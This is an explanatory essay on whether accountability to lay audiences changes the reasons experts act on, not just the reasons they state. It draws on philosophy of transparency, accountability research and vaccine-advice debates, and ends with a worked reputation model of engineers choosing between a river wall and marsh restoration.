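# How accountability to lay audiences changes the reasons experts act on

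## What does it mean for an expert to answer to a lay audience?

Many experts have to justify their decisions to people who lack their training. Doctors answer to patients and courts, heads of public agencies to legislators, and fund managers to the trustees whose money they invest. This duty affects what experts say. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have asked whether it also changes what experts do and their reasons for doing it. The effect on their reasons is the hardest to establish, because an expert can keep acting the same way for a different reason.

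Suppose a paediatrician examines a feverish baby who is breathing rather fast and has fed poorly. Many babies with a cold do the same, and the examination turns up nothing alarming, but she is sure that this baby is seriously ill and cannot say why. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a similar example in *Transparency is Surveillance*, where a skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention by taking in skin tone, movement and eye contact together. Doctors report this experience in ordinary practice too. In *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues studied general practitioners and community paediatricians in Flanders. They defined a gut feeling as an intuitive sense that something is wrong even if the clinician is unsure why, and distinguished it from a "clinical impression", which a doctor can explain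 by pointing to symptoms and signs.

When a paediatrician sends a baby to hospital, she must record a reason that both the parents and, years later, a court could understand. "The baby looked wrong to me" is unlikely to be enough, so she writes about the baby's breathing and feeding.

### The reason, the record and the act

Her *operative reason* for admitting the baby, the one she acts on, is how the baby looks. Her *stated reason*, the one she gives her audience, is the baby's breathing and feeding.

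The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives "the agent's operative reason" as another name for what philosophers more often call a motivating reason, a consideration that the agent takes to favour an action and in light of which she acts. Philosophers distinguish it from a normative reason, a consideration that really does favour the action. In the entry's example, a government taxes sugary drinks because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The tax may also reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it. If ministers then defend the tax by talking about obesity, they give a sound reason that they did not act on. An audience therefore cannot tell from the quality of a stated reason whether it was the operative one.

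Having to answer to others can change any one of these three things without changing the other two. Often only the stated reason changes. A doctor who used to write "looks unwell, admit" in babies' notes learns that lawyers read them and starts to write about breathing and feeding, but she still admits the same babies because of the same look.

In another clinic, the doctor still writes "looks unwell" and still acts on how the baby looks, but she knows that such a brief note would justify two hours of observation and not a night in hospital. Her action therefore changes, and she watches the baby instead of admitting it. She now also considers that she could not defend an admission. This limits her options, but her reason for keeping the baby at all is still that it looks unwell.

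When only the operative reason changes, the change is very hard to see. Suppose a doctor has for years admitted babies because they looked ill but recorded their fast breathing as the reason, and after enough of these notes she begins to decide by the breathing. When a baby both looks ill and breathes fast, her decision and her note are the same as before. The change shows only when the two signs disagree, as when a baby looks ill but breathes normally. She would once have admitted that baby, but now she sends it home.

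Family doctors in Oxfordshire describe adjusting their stated reasons in much this way. *GPs’ use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk* (Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 19 general practitioners who had referred patients to a cancer pathway whose official criteria include the GP's gut feeling. Even so, doctors described searching the referral guidelines for a way to fit the patient in and ordering extra tests to support the request. One said she would never write in a referral letter that she had a gut feeling. Her readers were the hospital staff who sort referrals, not laypeople, and GPs had some cause to worry about them. *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) found accounts of specialists rejecting such referrals for lack of clinical evidence.

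People commonly act on several reasons at once, and scrutiny may change how much weight an expert gives to each. For example, a GP who orders a blood test to back up a hunch may get an abnormal result. She then has a second reason as real as the first, so citing it need not be pretence.

### Accountability, transparency and the lay audience

*Accountability* is the expectation that one may have to justify a judgement or action to others, who may reward or punish. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government, describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences can be informal, such as having to account for oneself in front of television cameras.

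*Transparency* means making information about one's activities available for others to use in their decisions. Bovens does not count this as accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what an organisation publishes. Posting admission figures online makes a hospital transparent, but it does not make the hospital accountable in the way that the paediatrician in court is. Nguyen draws the distinction differently, reserving "accountability" for formal processes of evaluation and sanction and arguing that constant scrutiny is an intrusion even without them.

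Bovens and Nguyen would disagree about a doctor who owes a patient's parents an explanation but fears nothing worse than their bad opinion. Bovens could call her accountable, whereas on Nguyen's usage she is merely under observation. Bovens's broader usage is more helpful for understanding how experts deliberate, because a doctor can adapt her decisions to questions that nobody ends up asking. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that people basically give accounts after they act, though policy-makers may anticipate having to give them. Only this anticipation can affect the reasons for the original decision.

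A *lay audience* consists of observers, such as patients, voters, legislators or trustees, who lack the training to assess the expert's reasons directly. Whether someone is a layperson depends on the subject, not on their intelligence. In Nguyen's example, a nuclear scientist is likely to be a layperson in medicine. Lack of time can have the same effect as lack of training. A scientist who becomes a chief executive may be well able to judge the company's research but never have the time.

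Lay audiences also know some relevant things. The parents know what their baby is like on an ordinary day. Among the Flemish doctors, parents' concern that an illness was different from anything before was the strongest contextual influence on whether the doctor had a gut feeling.

### Two kinds of specialist ground

*Specialist grounds* are reasons whose strength only someone with the relevant training or experience can judge. A *publicly intelligible reason* is one whose strength a lay audience can judge for itself, such as the fact that a baby has not fed since morning. Fast breathing is also more or less publicly intelligible once somebody has explained what is normal.

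Some of an expert's reasons are explicit but technical. Nguyen mentions a climate scientist assessing a computer model, and a statistician judging whether a colleague has "p-hacked" a result (tried one analysis after another until something looked statistically significant). Even when every step of such reasoning is written down, a lay reader cannot tell whether it is any good. Other reasons are tacit. A surgeon has a feel for which cutting angles are dangerous, and an experienced teacher can hear whether a student is thinking or parroting. Like the paediatrician, they perceive something they cannot fully put into words.

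The distinction affects what a lay audience can do when it can't judge an expert's reasons itself. Parents or a court can ask a second specialist to read a technical argument. But nobody can check the paediatrician's perception from her notes, and even other paediatricians would have to see the baby. One of the Oxfordshire GPs described a partial solution. She takes cases that make her uneasy to a meeting, tells her colleagues which features bother her, and finds out whether the description alarms them too. This works only for the part of her perception that she manages to describe.

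How much of expertise is tacit is disputed. Nguyen follows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that beginners apply explicit rules and experts stop relying on them. Critics reply that experts can explain much of what they do. Nguyen concedes this, since the argument requires only that some important part of expertise is tacit. The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge can also shift. In Flanders, more experienced doctors were less likely to report a gut feeling separate from their clinical assessment, and Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually absorb whatever triggers the feeling into their conscious reasoning. If so, some knowledge develops in the reverse of the order Dreyfus described, starting as intuition and becoming something a doctor could write down.

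### How arrangements differ

Accountability involves several variables, which Tetlock and Mellers (2011) summarize in one question in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*: who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules and with what consequences? They write about intelligence analysts, but the question applies to any expert.

An expert's audience may be the public, a superior or a peer, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to another. A GP with 26 years' experience told Friedemann Smith and colleagues that if she is not happy managing a patient in the community, a senior surgeon will take the patient whatever the measurements show. The surgeon has presumably met such patients, but a juror without that experience has no comparable way of knowing how far to trust the GP's unease. Experts seldom get to choose between these audiences; the paediatrician,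 for example, has to write a single note for the parents, the hospital and the court.

It also matters whether the expert knows what the audience thinks, because if she does, she can simply agree with it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Julie Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that accountability tends to make people more self-critical when they respect the audience, do not know its views, and learn before committing themselves that they will have to answer to it. The paediatrician can usually tell what the parents want by the end of the consultation, but she cannot know what a judge might think in five years' time.

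If an expert learns only after deciding that she must answer to a lay audience, she can change how she explains the decision, but not the decision itself or her reasons for making it. According to Tetlock, people in that position put most of their effort into finding reasons why they were right.

An expert has to justify how she reached a decision under *process accountability*, and answer for its results, however she reached them, under *outcome accountability*. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, set out the usual case for each. Defenders of process accountability think it unfair and inefficient to hold people responsible for results beyond their control. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that approved procedures become ritual, and that people who must deliver results will look for better methods. Most real arrangements combine the two.

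The choice matters when experts act on tacit grounds. A rule that every admission must cite a listed sign limits the grounds on which the paediatrician may admit a child. A yearly count of her missed infections and needless admissions would leave her free to rely on her own impression of the child. But serious infection is rare. Of the 3,890 children in the Flemish study, hospitals admitted 21 with a serious infection, about one in 185, so a single doctor's tally could reflect little but luck for years. People also learn to manipulate the measures they are judged by. Tetlock and Mellers cite division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year, and who produced steady growth by adjusting the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the firm.

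Laboratory versions of these arrangements differ from real ones in how much people know about the standard they are judged by, which affects how to interpret all the laboratory results. According to Patil and colleagues, experimenters who hold people accountable for their process have mostly not told them what the evaluator considers a good process. Employees tend to know which procedures their organisation accepts. Someone who does not know the standard has reason to think broadly, while someone who does may just conform.

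### What would count as evidence

Any of these arrangements might influence what experts say they think or how they actually think, a distinction Tetlock and Mellers draw for intelligence analysts. The two may be closely related. Lerner and Tetlock, in their 1999 review of accountability research, see value in treating thought as an internalised dialogue, and an expert who rehearses her answers to an imagined questioner may already be thinking in the questioner's terms.

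To show that the reasons experts act on have changed, a study needs cases in which the specialist ground and the publicly intelligible reason support different decisions. For example, paediatricians could assess a series of babies, some of whom look ill but breathe normally while others look well but breathe fast. Half the paediatricians would expect to explain each decision to the parents, half would expect no questions, and all would know this before deciding. If those who expect questions respond less to how the baby looks and more to its breathing, then more than their wording has changed. The reasoning is counterfactual, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of Othello, who would not have killed Desdemona had he not believed her unfaithful.

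Even this result could be explained in two ways. The doctors may have stopped going by the look, or they may still go by it whenever they can defend the action they would choose by it. Nguyen calls the first case guidance and the second limitation, and calls it deception when experts just invent a public reason. A researcher could tell the first two apart by offering the doctors several actions that are equally easy to defend and seeing whether they still use the look to choose.

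Private records would also help. The Flemish doctors recorded their gut feeling and their clinical impression separately at the end of each consultation, before any further test results were available. If doctors under scrutiny did the same in confidence, a researcher would learn whether they still had gut feelings, though not whether those feelings influenced their decisions.

Removing the audience is a limited test of whether accountability changed the reasons an expert acted on. Tetlock described to Beck what he calls elastic-band shifts, in which people move towards the audience's position and snap back when the audience disappears. Snapping back suggests that the expert never lost her own view, but she may still have acted on the audience's view while people were watching.

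Most studies observe only actions or statements, largely because hospital and court files contain decisions and written justifications but not tacit grounds. A researcher who compares files from before and after a reform might find that admissions fell. The files would be the same whether the doctors had stopped trusting their eyes or had looked harder, because they had to explain themselves, and found that more of the babies were well.

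When doctors explain their reasons to an interviewer, they are stating them to another audience. The Oxfordshire GPs frankly told their interviewers what they left out of referral letters, but some also worked hard to distance their gut feelings from anything "magical" or resembling a "sixth sense", because they feared seeming unscientific.

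## Why might explaining themselves to outsiders change what experts do?

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that openness can make people less honest. She said that people who know the public will see everything they write "may massage the truth". Head teachers write bland reports, and employers write references with almost no information.

An employer who found a former clerk clever but unreliable might write only that he worked there for three years. Her opinion of him hasn't changed, and she still wouldn't rehire him. On O'Neill's account, transparency changes the reasons people state but not their decisions. It damages trust because readers learn that references mean little. In a later talk, summarised in Falling Walls' *How Intelligent Accountability Can Stop Bureaucratic Excess and Improve Governance*, O'Neill called for more intelligent forms of oversight.

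Nguyen calls O'Neill's point the deception argument and thinks the problem goes further. Experts who would be caught giving a false reason, or who are unwilling to give one, may restrict themselves to actions they can defend in public, in which case the audience has changed what they do.

### From having to explain to acting differently

Nguyen's "epistemic intrusion" argument runs roughly as follows:

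1. Public transparency requires experts to justify what they do to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the reasons on which experts act.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to justify themselves in terms that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do, to varying degrees.

Nguyen uses "public transparency" narrowly, to mean opening expert work to assessment by the public or its non-expert representatives. Transparency in this sense requires justification to non-experts almost by definition. Publishing information is not enough. If an economist puts raw spreadsheets online, only another economist can use them, so somebody has to simplify them for the public, often into a single number.

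The argument depends mostly on the claim that outsiders cannot grasp many expert reasons. The examples of the statistician who spots p-hacking and the paediatrician who sees at a glance that a baby is ill both support this claim. Nguyen adds that outsiders often misjudge what an activity is for, or what doing it well looks like. For example, people who don't climb tend to think the hardest rock climbs are steep overhangs with big leaps. Many of those are fairly easy for a decent climber, and many of the hardest climbs are less steep and need small, delicate movements.

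Experts feel pressure to use an audience's terms when they need something from it. For years, Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, based its ratings mainly on how little each charity spent on running costs. Donors followed the ratings, so charities cut staff and equipment, sometimes so much that they worked less well. They could not just reply that the extra staff were worth the money, because donors had no way to check. Nguyen admits using the rating for years because it looked sensible to someone who knew almost nothing about charities.

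Whether this pressure distorts what experts do depends on how they respond to it.

### One decision, four responses

Suppose that a philosophy department at a state university has to decide whether to keep a difficult first-year seminar. The lecturers think it is the best thing they teach, because students who arrive certain of everything leave less certain. But some students fail it, and a few of those leave the university. The legislators who fund the university cannot tell whether a student has become more thoughtful, so they ask about graduation rates. (Nguyen, who used to compile such reports for a philosophy department, describes legislators asking for much the same figures.)

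The department might keep the seminar and report that it helps students graduate, though none of the lecturers believes this. This is *deception*, and the reason the lecturers act on is still the seminar's effect on students' thinking.

Now suppose that the legislators set a minimum graduation rate, and the seminar would take the department below it. The lecturers drop the seminar, but they still replace it with the course that they think teaches students most, out of those that keep the department above the minimum. In this case, which Nguyen calls *limitation*, the lecturers use their expertise to choose from fewer options.

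If the university pays the department for every student who graduates, the lecturers have a reason to raise the graduation rate even when it is already above the minimum. They weigh the money against the value of the seminar, and might keep the seminar if the sum is small. This is *incentivised guidance*, in which the public measure has become one of their own reasons but competes with others.

Under *internalised guidance*, the lecturers have come to equate good teaching with a high graduation rate, so they have no other standard to weigh against it. They drop the seminar and believe they have improved the curriculum.

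In every case except deception, the seminar may disappear from the timetable, and an outsider could not tell from the timetable which case had occurred. But if the legislators lost interest in graduation rates, lecturers who had only worked within a limit or responded to financial incentives would have reason to bring the seminar back, while those who had internalised the measure would not.

Nguyen argues that people internalise a clear number because it spares them difficult judgements about value and makes it easy to justify themselves to others. This can happen without any formal penalty. Anyone can look up a scholar's h-index (the largest number *n* such that *n* of the scholar's articles have at least *n* citations each), and many scholars care about theirs even where their university ignores it. Imagined questions may have a similar effect on belief. Nguyen cites the philosopher Sophia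 Dandelet's example of a woman who believes that someone has sexually harassed her. She thinks about the sceptical questions she would face if she told anybody, starts to demand more evidence from herself, and becomes less sure of her belief.

### Why closer checking matters

Deception is easiest when the expert controls the evidence. A doctor who fills in her own forms can make a patient appear to fit the official criteria. Nguyen suspects that O'Neill, who was thinking about medicine, considered only deception because doctors at the time still had this freedom. The philosophy department has less freedom to deceive because the university keeps the graduation records. Once legislators can compare students who took the seminar with students who did not, the department's false claim is likely to fail. The department then has to improve the numbers, which means changing what it teaches.

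Checking explains the move from deception to limitation better than it explains the later moves. Once a department has met a strictly enforced minimum, it can go back to its own judgement, just as an arts funder that must show decent box-office returns can still choose among commercially viable plays by merit. Guidance requires a further incentive, such as a reward that grows with the score or a ranking in which there is always someone to overtake. Law schools had such a ranking, and in the research Nguyen cites, most administrators went from weighing it against other values to treating it as their main goal within about a decade.

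The effect also depends on what the audience inspects. Nguyen distinguishes output transparency, in which experts show results that outsiders can understand, from deliberative transparency, in which they must give outsiders a reason for each action. This is close to the distinction between outcome and process accountability. If legislators look only at graduation rates, the lecturers can teach however they like as long as students graduate. If legislators also ask why the course includes this book, or why it spends four weeks on one argument, the lecturers need a public reason for every choice they would otherwise have made using their own judgement. Moore (2018) concludes in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that when non-experts hold experts accountable for their process, the audience's judgement in effect replaces the experts' own.

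Judging experts by results can still do harm if the audience chooses the wrong result. The US State Department's reports on sex trafficking rate countries by counting arrests and convictions of traffickers. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose study Nguyen draws on, points out that reducing poverty also reduces trafficking but leaves fewer traffickers to convict. A government that reduces trafficking this way looks like it is failing in the reports. Nguyen's alternative is for the public to set a broad aim, such as a good education, and let experts work out what would achieve it. The public then has to trust the experts about the goal as well as the method.

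### Audiences without training, time or shared experience

Nguyen separates two reasons why an audience may press for oversimple justifications. In the *inexpert oversight problem*, overseers lack the training to assess experts' real justifications. In the *information pipeline problem*, they lack the time, as when a scientist becomes a chief executive. Having fewer things to oversee would help the chief executive, but a legislator without the relevant training could not assess a climate model even with more time. The general public has both problems, and each additional profession that opens its work to public scrutiny leaves the public with less time for each.

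The public includes climatologists and surgeons, so as a whole it may have knowledge that most of its members lack. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that diverse groups do better because they pool what their members know. Nguyen replies that the group must still recognise the right answer when a member offers it. In a vote on a climate model, the few climatologists have no more influence than anyone else unless they can teach the others enough statistics and modelling in the time available.

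Nguyen's second argument does not depend on expertise in the usual sense. It concerns *intimate reasons*, which only members of some group can understand, or whose full force only they can feel. In one dispute Nguyen witnessed, a university's support programme for LGBTQ+ students wanted to set up spaces that only those students could enter. The staff knew from their own lives what constant harassment is like, but most of the administrators who had to approve the plan did not. The administrators understood the reasons in outline, but gave more weight to the worry that such a space was discriminatory. The university had hired the staff partly for their experience, then asked them to justify their plans to people who lacked it.

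Review by fellow experts would not entirely solve this problem. Even two anthropology departments with exactly the same specialties would each have a history and a way of talking that the other could misread. Nguyen concedes that many philosophers take reasons to be public by nature, and offers only a sketch of a reply. Words can't convey the jagged textures of Thelonious Monk's piano playing to someone who has never heard it, but people who have heard it can discuss it and give each other reasons to listen.

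The argument is open to abuse, because a group whose shared sensibility is really a shared prejudice could also say that outsiders would not understand. The administrators could not tell from the request alone which kind of group they were dealing with, and members of a prejudiced group might not know that they were prejudiced.

### The case for making experts explain

Jeremy Bentham thought that because officials have power and power corrupts, "suspicion cannot possibly be carried to too high a pitch" in framing laws. He saw constant publicity as the protection against this corruption. Moore finds in Bentham a reply to the idea that transparency and trust are opposed. Distrust leads people to scrutinise officials and build safeguards, which make officials more likely to behave well and so give people better grounds for trusting them.

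Publicity can improve decisions even if it leaves motives as they were. The political theorist Jon Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Suppose a minister wants a new road to run past her brother's hotel. She can't give parliament that reason, so she says the road will prevent accidents. If the accident figures then point to a junction on the other side of town, she may have to build the road there, although she cares no more about accidents than before.

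A requirement to give public reasons blocks actions that have none, whether the real reason is to favour a brother's hotel or a judgement formed over thirty years of looking at babies. Nguyen calls this process limitation, and accepts that bias and corruption, like expertise, thrive where judgements go unexplained. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many unexplained judgements come from expertise and how many from bias or corruption. Suppose doctors at a hospital request 100 admissions a year that they cannot defend on paper. If 90 come from expert judgement and 10 are favours to friends, a rule against undefended admissions turns away 90 patients who need a bed to stop 10 who don't. If the numbers are reversed, the rule looks sensible. The harm from each kind of mistake matters too, since missing one case of meningitis may be worse than wasting several beds.

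The filter stops only self-serving acts for which nobody can find a respectable reason. It would not stop the ministers who tax sugary drinks to raise the value of their own shares, because they can cite child obesity as the reason.

Bentham's argument applies most directly to politicians, whose job is to act on the public's behalf and who usually need no specialist knowledge to do it. But doctors and scientists hold power too, and people have a democratic claim to know why others are making decisions that will shape their lives, whether or not explaining improves those decisions. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) treats transparency as an ethical obligation for a similar reason. When institutions present decisions as settled facts and hide the uncertainty behind them, people disengage because they have not been allowed to follow the reasoning, and better public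 relations cannot make up for that.

Moore recalls a 1961 survey in which 90 per cent of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. One reason was that they feared, without good evidence, that patients might kill themselves. Doctors who had to justify their decisions to patients could not have followed this policy, so a duty to explain would have changed what they did by removing a bad reason for silence.

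Patients also know things about what is good for them that doctors don't. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, imagines an operation that would reduce a patient's chronic pain but prevent visits to the grandchildren for six months. A surgeon has no special knowledge of which matters more. Nguyen agrees that in such cases an expert who defers to the patient loses nothing, and applies the point to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. Including data on social class makes the predictions more accurate but tends to lead to harsher recommendations for poorer people. The developers know how to build either version, but they can't tell from their training which is fair.

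### When is a change a distortion?

The epistemic intrusion argument is easiest to doubt where it moves from pressure to distortion, because an expert who has to explain herself may discover that she was wrong. Moore cites the sociologist Steven Epstein's account of AIDS activists who challenged researchers over how to run clinical trials. The activists accepted medical science but objected to particular practices they thought were holding it back. Because expert knowledge is seldom complete, exchanges of this kind can teach both sides something, even if the critics begin with an inaccurate picture of research.

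The word "distorts" assumes that the experts' original reasons were better than their new ones. Nguyen provides a counterexample. Philosophers used to hire colleagues largely on an intuitive sense of who was "good at philosophy", which helped keep the profession white and male, and it took plain numbers to expose this. A department that began asking whether it could defend each choice would be acting on different reasons, and probably better ones. If it then hired purely by counting publications, it would lose its members' trained sense of quality as well as their bias.

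Nguyen's evidence is also narrower than the argument. Most of the cases involve metrics, which Nguyen chose as the most intrusive form of transparency. A graduation rate leaves no room for a caveat, but a paediatrician talking to parents can say that she is worried, that she can't fully explain why, and that she has seen this before. These cases show that an audience can change what organisations aim at, but they are much weaker evidence that having to explain decisions in words changes an individual expert's reasons for acting.

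A case Watson takes from the sociologist Harry Collins has the same limitation. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, an old North Sea oil installation. Environmental groups objected, some academics supported them, and Shell gave in and cut the installation up on land. A later analysis, which all sides accepted, found that sinking it would have been better for the environment. Outside pressure made the decision worse, but Shell's engineers may well have still thought they were right.

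### Can experts translate their reasons?

If experts could explain their reasons in ordinary language without losing anything, they could satisfy a lay audience and still act as they thought best. A 2025 debate in the philosophy journal *Diametros* is partly about how far they can do this. The debate began with *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* (Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, 2023), which discusses a decision from September 2021. The committee that advises the British government on vaccination declined to recommend Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15, whereas experts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them. The committee explained its decision by saying that the size of the possible harms was uncertain and that the margin of benefit, mainly to health, was too small. A few days later the British government authorised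 the vaccine for this age group, citing disruption to schooling and mental health as well. Giubilini and colleagues think that experts deserve more trust when they openly acknowledge such uncertainty and disagreement, and the value judgements behind their advice.

Any parent can understand the committee's statement but not judge whether the margin of benefit was small, because that depends on data about rare heart inflammation. The committee had explained its conclusion and the outline of its reasoning in plain terms, but parents still had to trust its judgment of how strong the reason was. In that sense, a specialist reason can become easy to understand without becoming a publicly intelligible one.

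*Expertise, Values, Scientific Advice* (*Diametros*, 2025) argues that the main problem in the disagreement over vaccinating children was an unclear standard, not scientific dissent. Nobody had settled which benefits should count, or for whom. Parents can judge as well as virologists whether a child's schooling should count, and a committee that has to explain itself to parents is more likely to notice that it has been answering that question.

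Almassi (2025), in *Glass Hospitals*, objects to the metaphor of transparency because outsiders can't simply see experts' work; someone has to interpret it for them. For example, a doctor has to decide whether a dissenting view is prominent enough to mention. Andrew Wakefield still maintains that vaccines cause autism, long after his research was retracted. A doctor who ignores the subject with a parent who trusts Wakefield will leave the fear in place, but raising it with another parent wastes the appointment and may make the claim seem respectable. Almassi wants doctors to adapt what they say to each person, but this gives them more discretion, and a patient is no better able to check a doctor's choice of interpretation than the original diagnosis.

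### Can trust fill the gap?

The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denies that scientists have any basic duty to be transparent, open, sincere or honest. As Moore sets out the reasoning, a layperson who accepts a scientist's claim assumes that people should accept whatever meets scientific standards. The layperson also assumes that scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation of why scientists make a claim is that it meets those standards. Most climate sceptics doubt the institutions, not the standards. But many people judge the institutions by a "folk philosophy of science" that bears little resemblance to real research, so showing them real research can make them distrust scientists who are doing nothing wrong.

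John's main example is "Climategate". In 2009, just before an international climate summit, someone released emails involving climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. One described a colleague's "trick" for combining temperature records, and another discussed keeping two papers out of a United Nations report. Investigators found nothing like fraud, according to Moore, but many readers had already drawn their own conclusions. *Extract from Chapter 50 Climategate* (2013) reports a US poll taken six weeks later. Just over half of respondents had followed the story, and 47 per cent of those said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening. Some of them presumably doubted it already, so the figure does not show how many people changed their minds.

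John recommends "well-leading" speech, the benevolent counterpart of misleading. He thinks scientists should guide laypeople towards the beliefs that the evidence best supports, even if this means glossing over complications or sounding more precise than they can be. O'Neill complained that transparency drives people to deceive, and John's remedy is in effect a mild form of deception. If it worked, scientists could satisfy the public and still use specialist reasons among themselves. Moore thinks experts already do this, and quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who hears endless disagreement about trade agreements in seminars but finds that economists drop the caveats in public.

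Moore objects that well-leading fails as soon as the audience finds out about it, and that it works only on people who already trust the speaker. In Climategate, signs that researchers had tried to evade requests for information made matters worse. A test that Almassi takes from the philosopher Annette Baier also counts against well-leading. Trust is morally bad if one party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. A scientist who relies on the public's mistaken picture of science fails this test, but a paediatrician who openly says she is going on instinct passes it.

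Other critics are also unpersuaded by John's position. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects it as paternalism about what people should know. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, finds John's arguments weak when applied to science journalism. *Lying increases trust in science* accepts an uncomfortable part of the diagnosis, that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. Lying would then be the most effective way to gain trust, but the paper recommends teaching people that science is fallible, so that bad news no longer shocks them.

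In the *Diametros* debate, Watson doubts that openness would win much trust, because people often decide whom to believe on other grounds. In one British study, consumers made fairly reasonable estimates of the safety of a genetically modified food, but became much less confident in it when they heard that the government was satisfied. These findings concern whether the public believes experts, and don't show whether experts who explain themselves start to act on different reasons. However, an expert who expects the public to disbelieve her whatever she says has less to gain from changing her reasons to suit them.

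Laypeople seldom judge experts on their own. They rely on what Moore calls trust proxies, such as a parliamentary inquiry, a newspaper, or the AIDS group ACT UP. ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge researchers, and its interests were close to those of patients. *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research* (Popa, 2025) also shifts attention from trustworthy experts to trustworthy institutions. People can also rely on scientific consensus, but Schipani notes in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science* that most policy-relevant science has not reached a robust consensus.

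A well-informed proxy should reduce the pressure on experts, who can then give something closer to their real reasons. But the public still has to decide whether to trust the proxy. Nguyen points out that if a drug regulator must justify each ruling in terms any voter could assess, the restriction returns indirectly, through the regulator.

Nguyen's compromise is to open experts' records occasionally to look for corruption and bias, and otherwise leave them to work. This is in tension with Nguyen's claim that security cameras exert pressure even when nobody is watching, because somebody could look at the recordings later. A paediatrician who does not know which of her admissions an inspector will question has reason to write up each one, and perhaps to decide it, as though it could be questioned. Inspectors could avoid some of this pressure by looking for patterns across many decisions, as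 the critics of philosophy hiring did when they used hiring numbers to expose bias without requiring a public reason for each appointment.

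## When does an expert gain by ignoring private knowledge?

Nguyen's argument concerns experts who have to give outsiders reasons. Economists have found that an audience can change what experts do even without asking for reasons. In their reputation models, an observer judges an expert's ability from her choices, and the expert chooses with that in mind.

In most of these models, the expert has private evidence, called a *signal*, about which of two options is right. The signal might be a technical calculation or a trained impression, and the observer can't assess it. Some experts have more accurate signals than others, so the observer starts with a belief about how likely this expert is to be one of the more accurate ones and revises it after seeing what the expert does. The revised belief is the expert's reputation. To find out whether experts would keep acting honestly, economists suppose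 that the observer expects them to follow their signals, then ask whether any expert would do better by ignoring hers.

### When the observer sees only the choice

Suppose a town council hires an engineer to choose between building a river wall and restoring a marsh upstream. The wall is the conventional option, and everyone knows it is right for 70 per cent of towns like this. The engineer takes measurements that the councillors cannot interpret. Half of engineers are good, and their measurements favour the right option 90 per cent of the time. The other half are weak, and their measurements favour it 60 per cent of the time. No engineer knows which kind she is, and this one cares only about how likely the council thinks she is to be good.

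With 1,000 engineers, each in a different town, the measurements would come out like this:

| Engineers | Favour wall, rightly | Favour wall, wrongly | Favour marsh, rightly | Favour marsh, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 good | 315 | 15 | 135 | 35 |
| 500 weak | 210 | 60 | 90 | 140 |
| All | 525 | 75 | 225 | 175 |

If they all follow their measurements, 600 build walls, and 330 of those are good engineers. The other 400 restore marshes, and only 170 of those are good. Bayes' rule gives the same result in probabilities. A good engineer's measurements favour the wall with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and a weak engineer's with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so:

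P(good | wall) = (0.5 × 0.66) / (0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.54) = 0.33 / 0.60 = 0.55

P(good | marsh) = (0.5 × 0.34) / (0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.46) = 0.17 / 0.40 = 0.425

If an engineer's measurements favour the marsh, the marsh is probably the right choice, since 225 of the 400 engineers in her position (about 56 per cent) are correct. But she builds the wall, because that would give her a reputation of 0.55, while restoring the marsh would give her 0.425.

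Every engineer in her position reasons the same way, so they all build walls. They are right 70 per cent of the time, but would be right 75 per cent of the time if they followed their measurements. Building walls doesn't improve their reputations either. Once councillors realise that everyone builds walls, they learn nothing about an engineer from a wall, and their belief stays at 0.5. Each engineer still builds one because councillors would take a marsh as a sign of poor measurements.

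Wolitzky's *Lecture 10* (2024) applies the same argument to a financial adviser. If everyone expects one asset to do much better than another, an adviser who always reported her signal honestly would look smarter when she recommended the favourite, so she has a reason to recommend it even when her signal points to the other asset.

The engineer might also care about protecting the town. Following her measurements raises her chance of being right by 0.125, from about 44 to 56 per cent, and lowers her reputation by the same amount. She therefore follows them if she cares more about being right than about moving the council from certainty that she is weak to certainty that she is good.

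### When the observer also learns the result

Suppose a flood soon shows the council which option was right. Of the 525 engineers who rightly built walls, 315 (60%) are good, as are 135 (60%) of the 225 who rightly restored marshes. Among engineers who chose wrongly, 20% are good, whether they built walls (15 of 75) or restored marshes (35 of 175). The council now judges an engineer by whether she was right, regardless of which option she chose.

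An engineer whose measurements favour the marsh can expect these reputations:

Restoring the marsh: 0.5625 × 0.6 + 0.4375 × 0.2 = 0.425

Building the wall: 0.4375 × 0.6 + 0.5625 × 0.2 = 0.375

An engineer now does better by acting on her measurements. If they favour the wall, she can expect 0.55 from building it and 0.25 from restoring the marsh.

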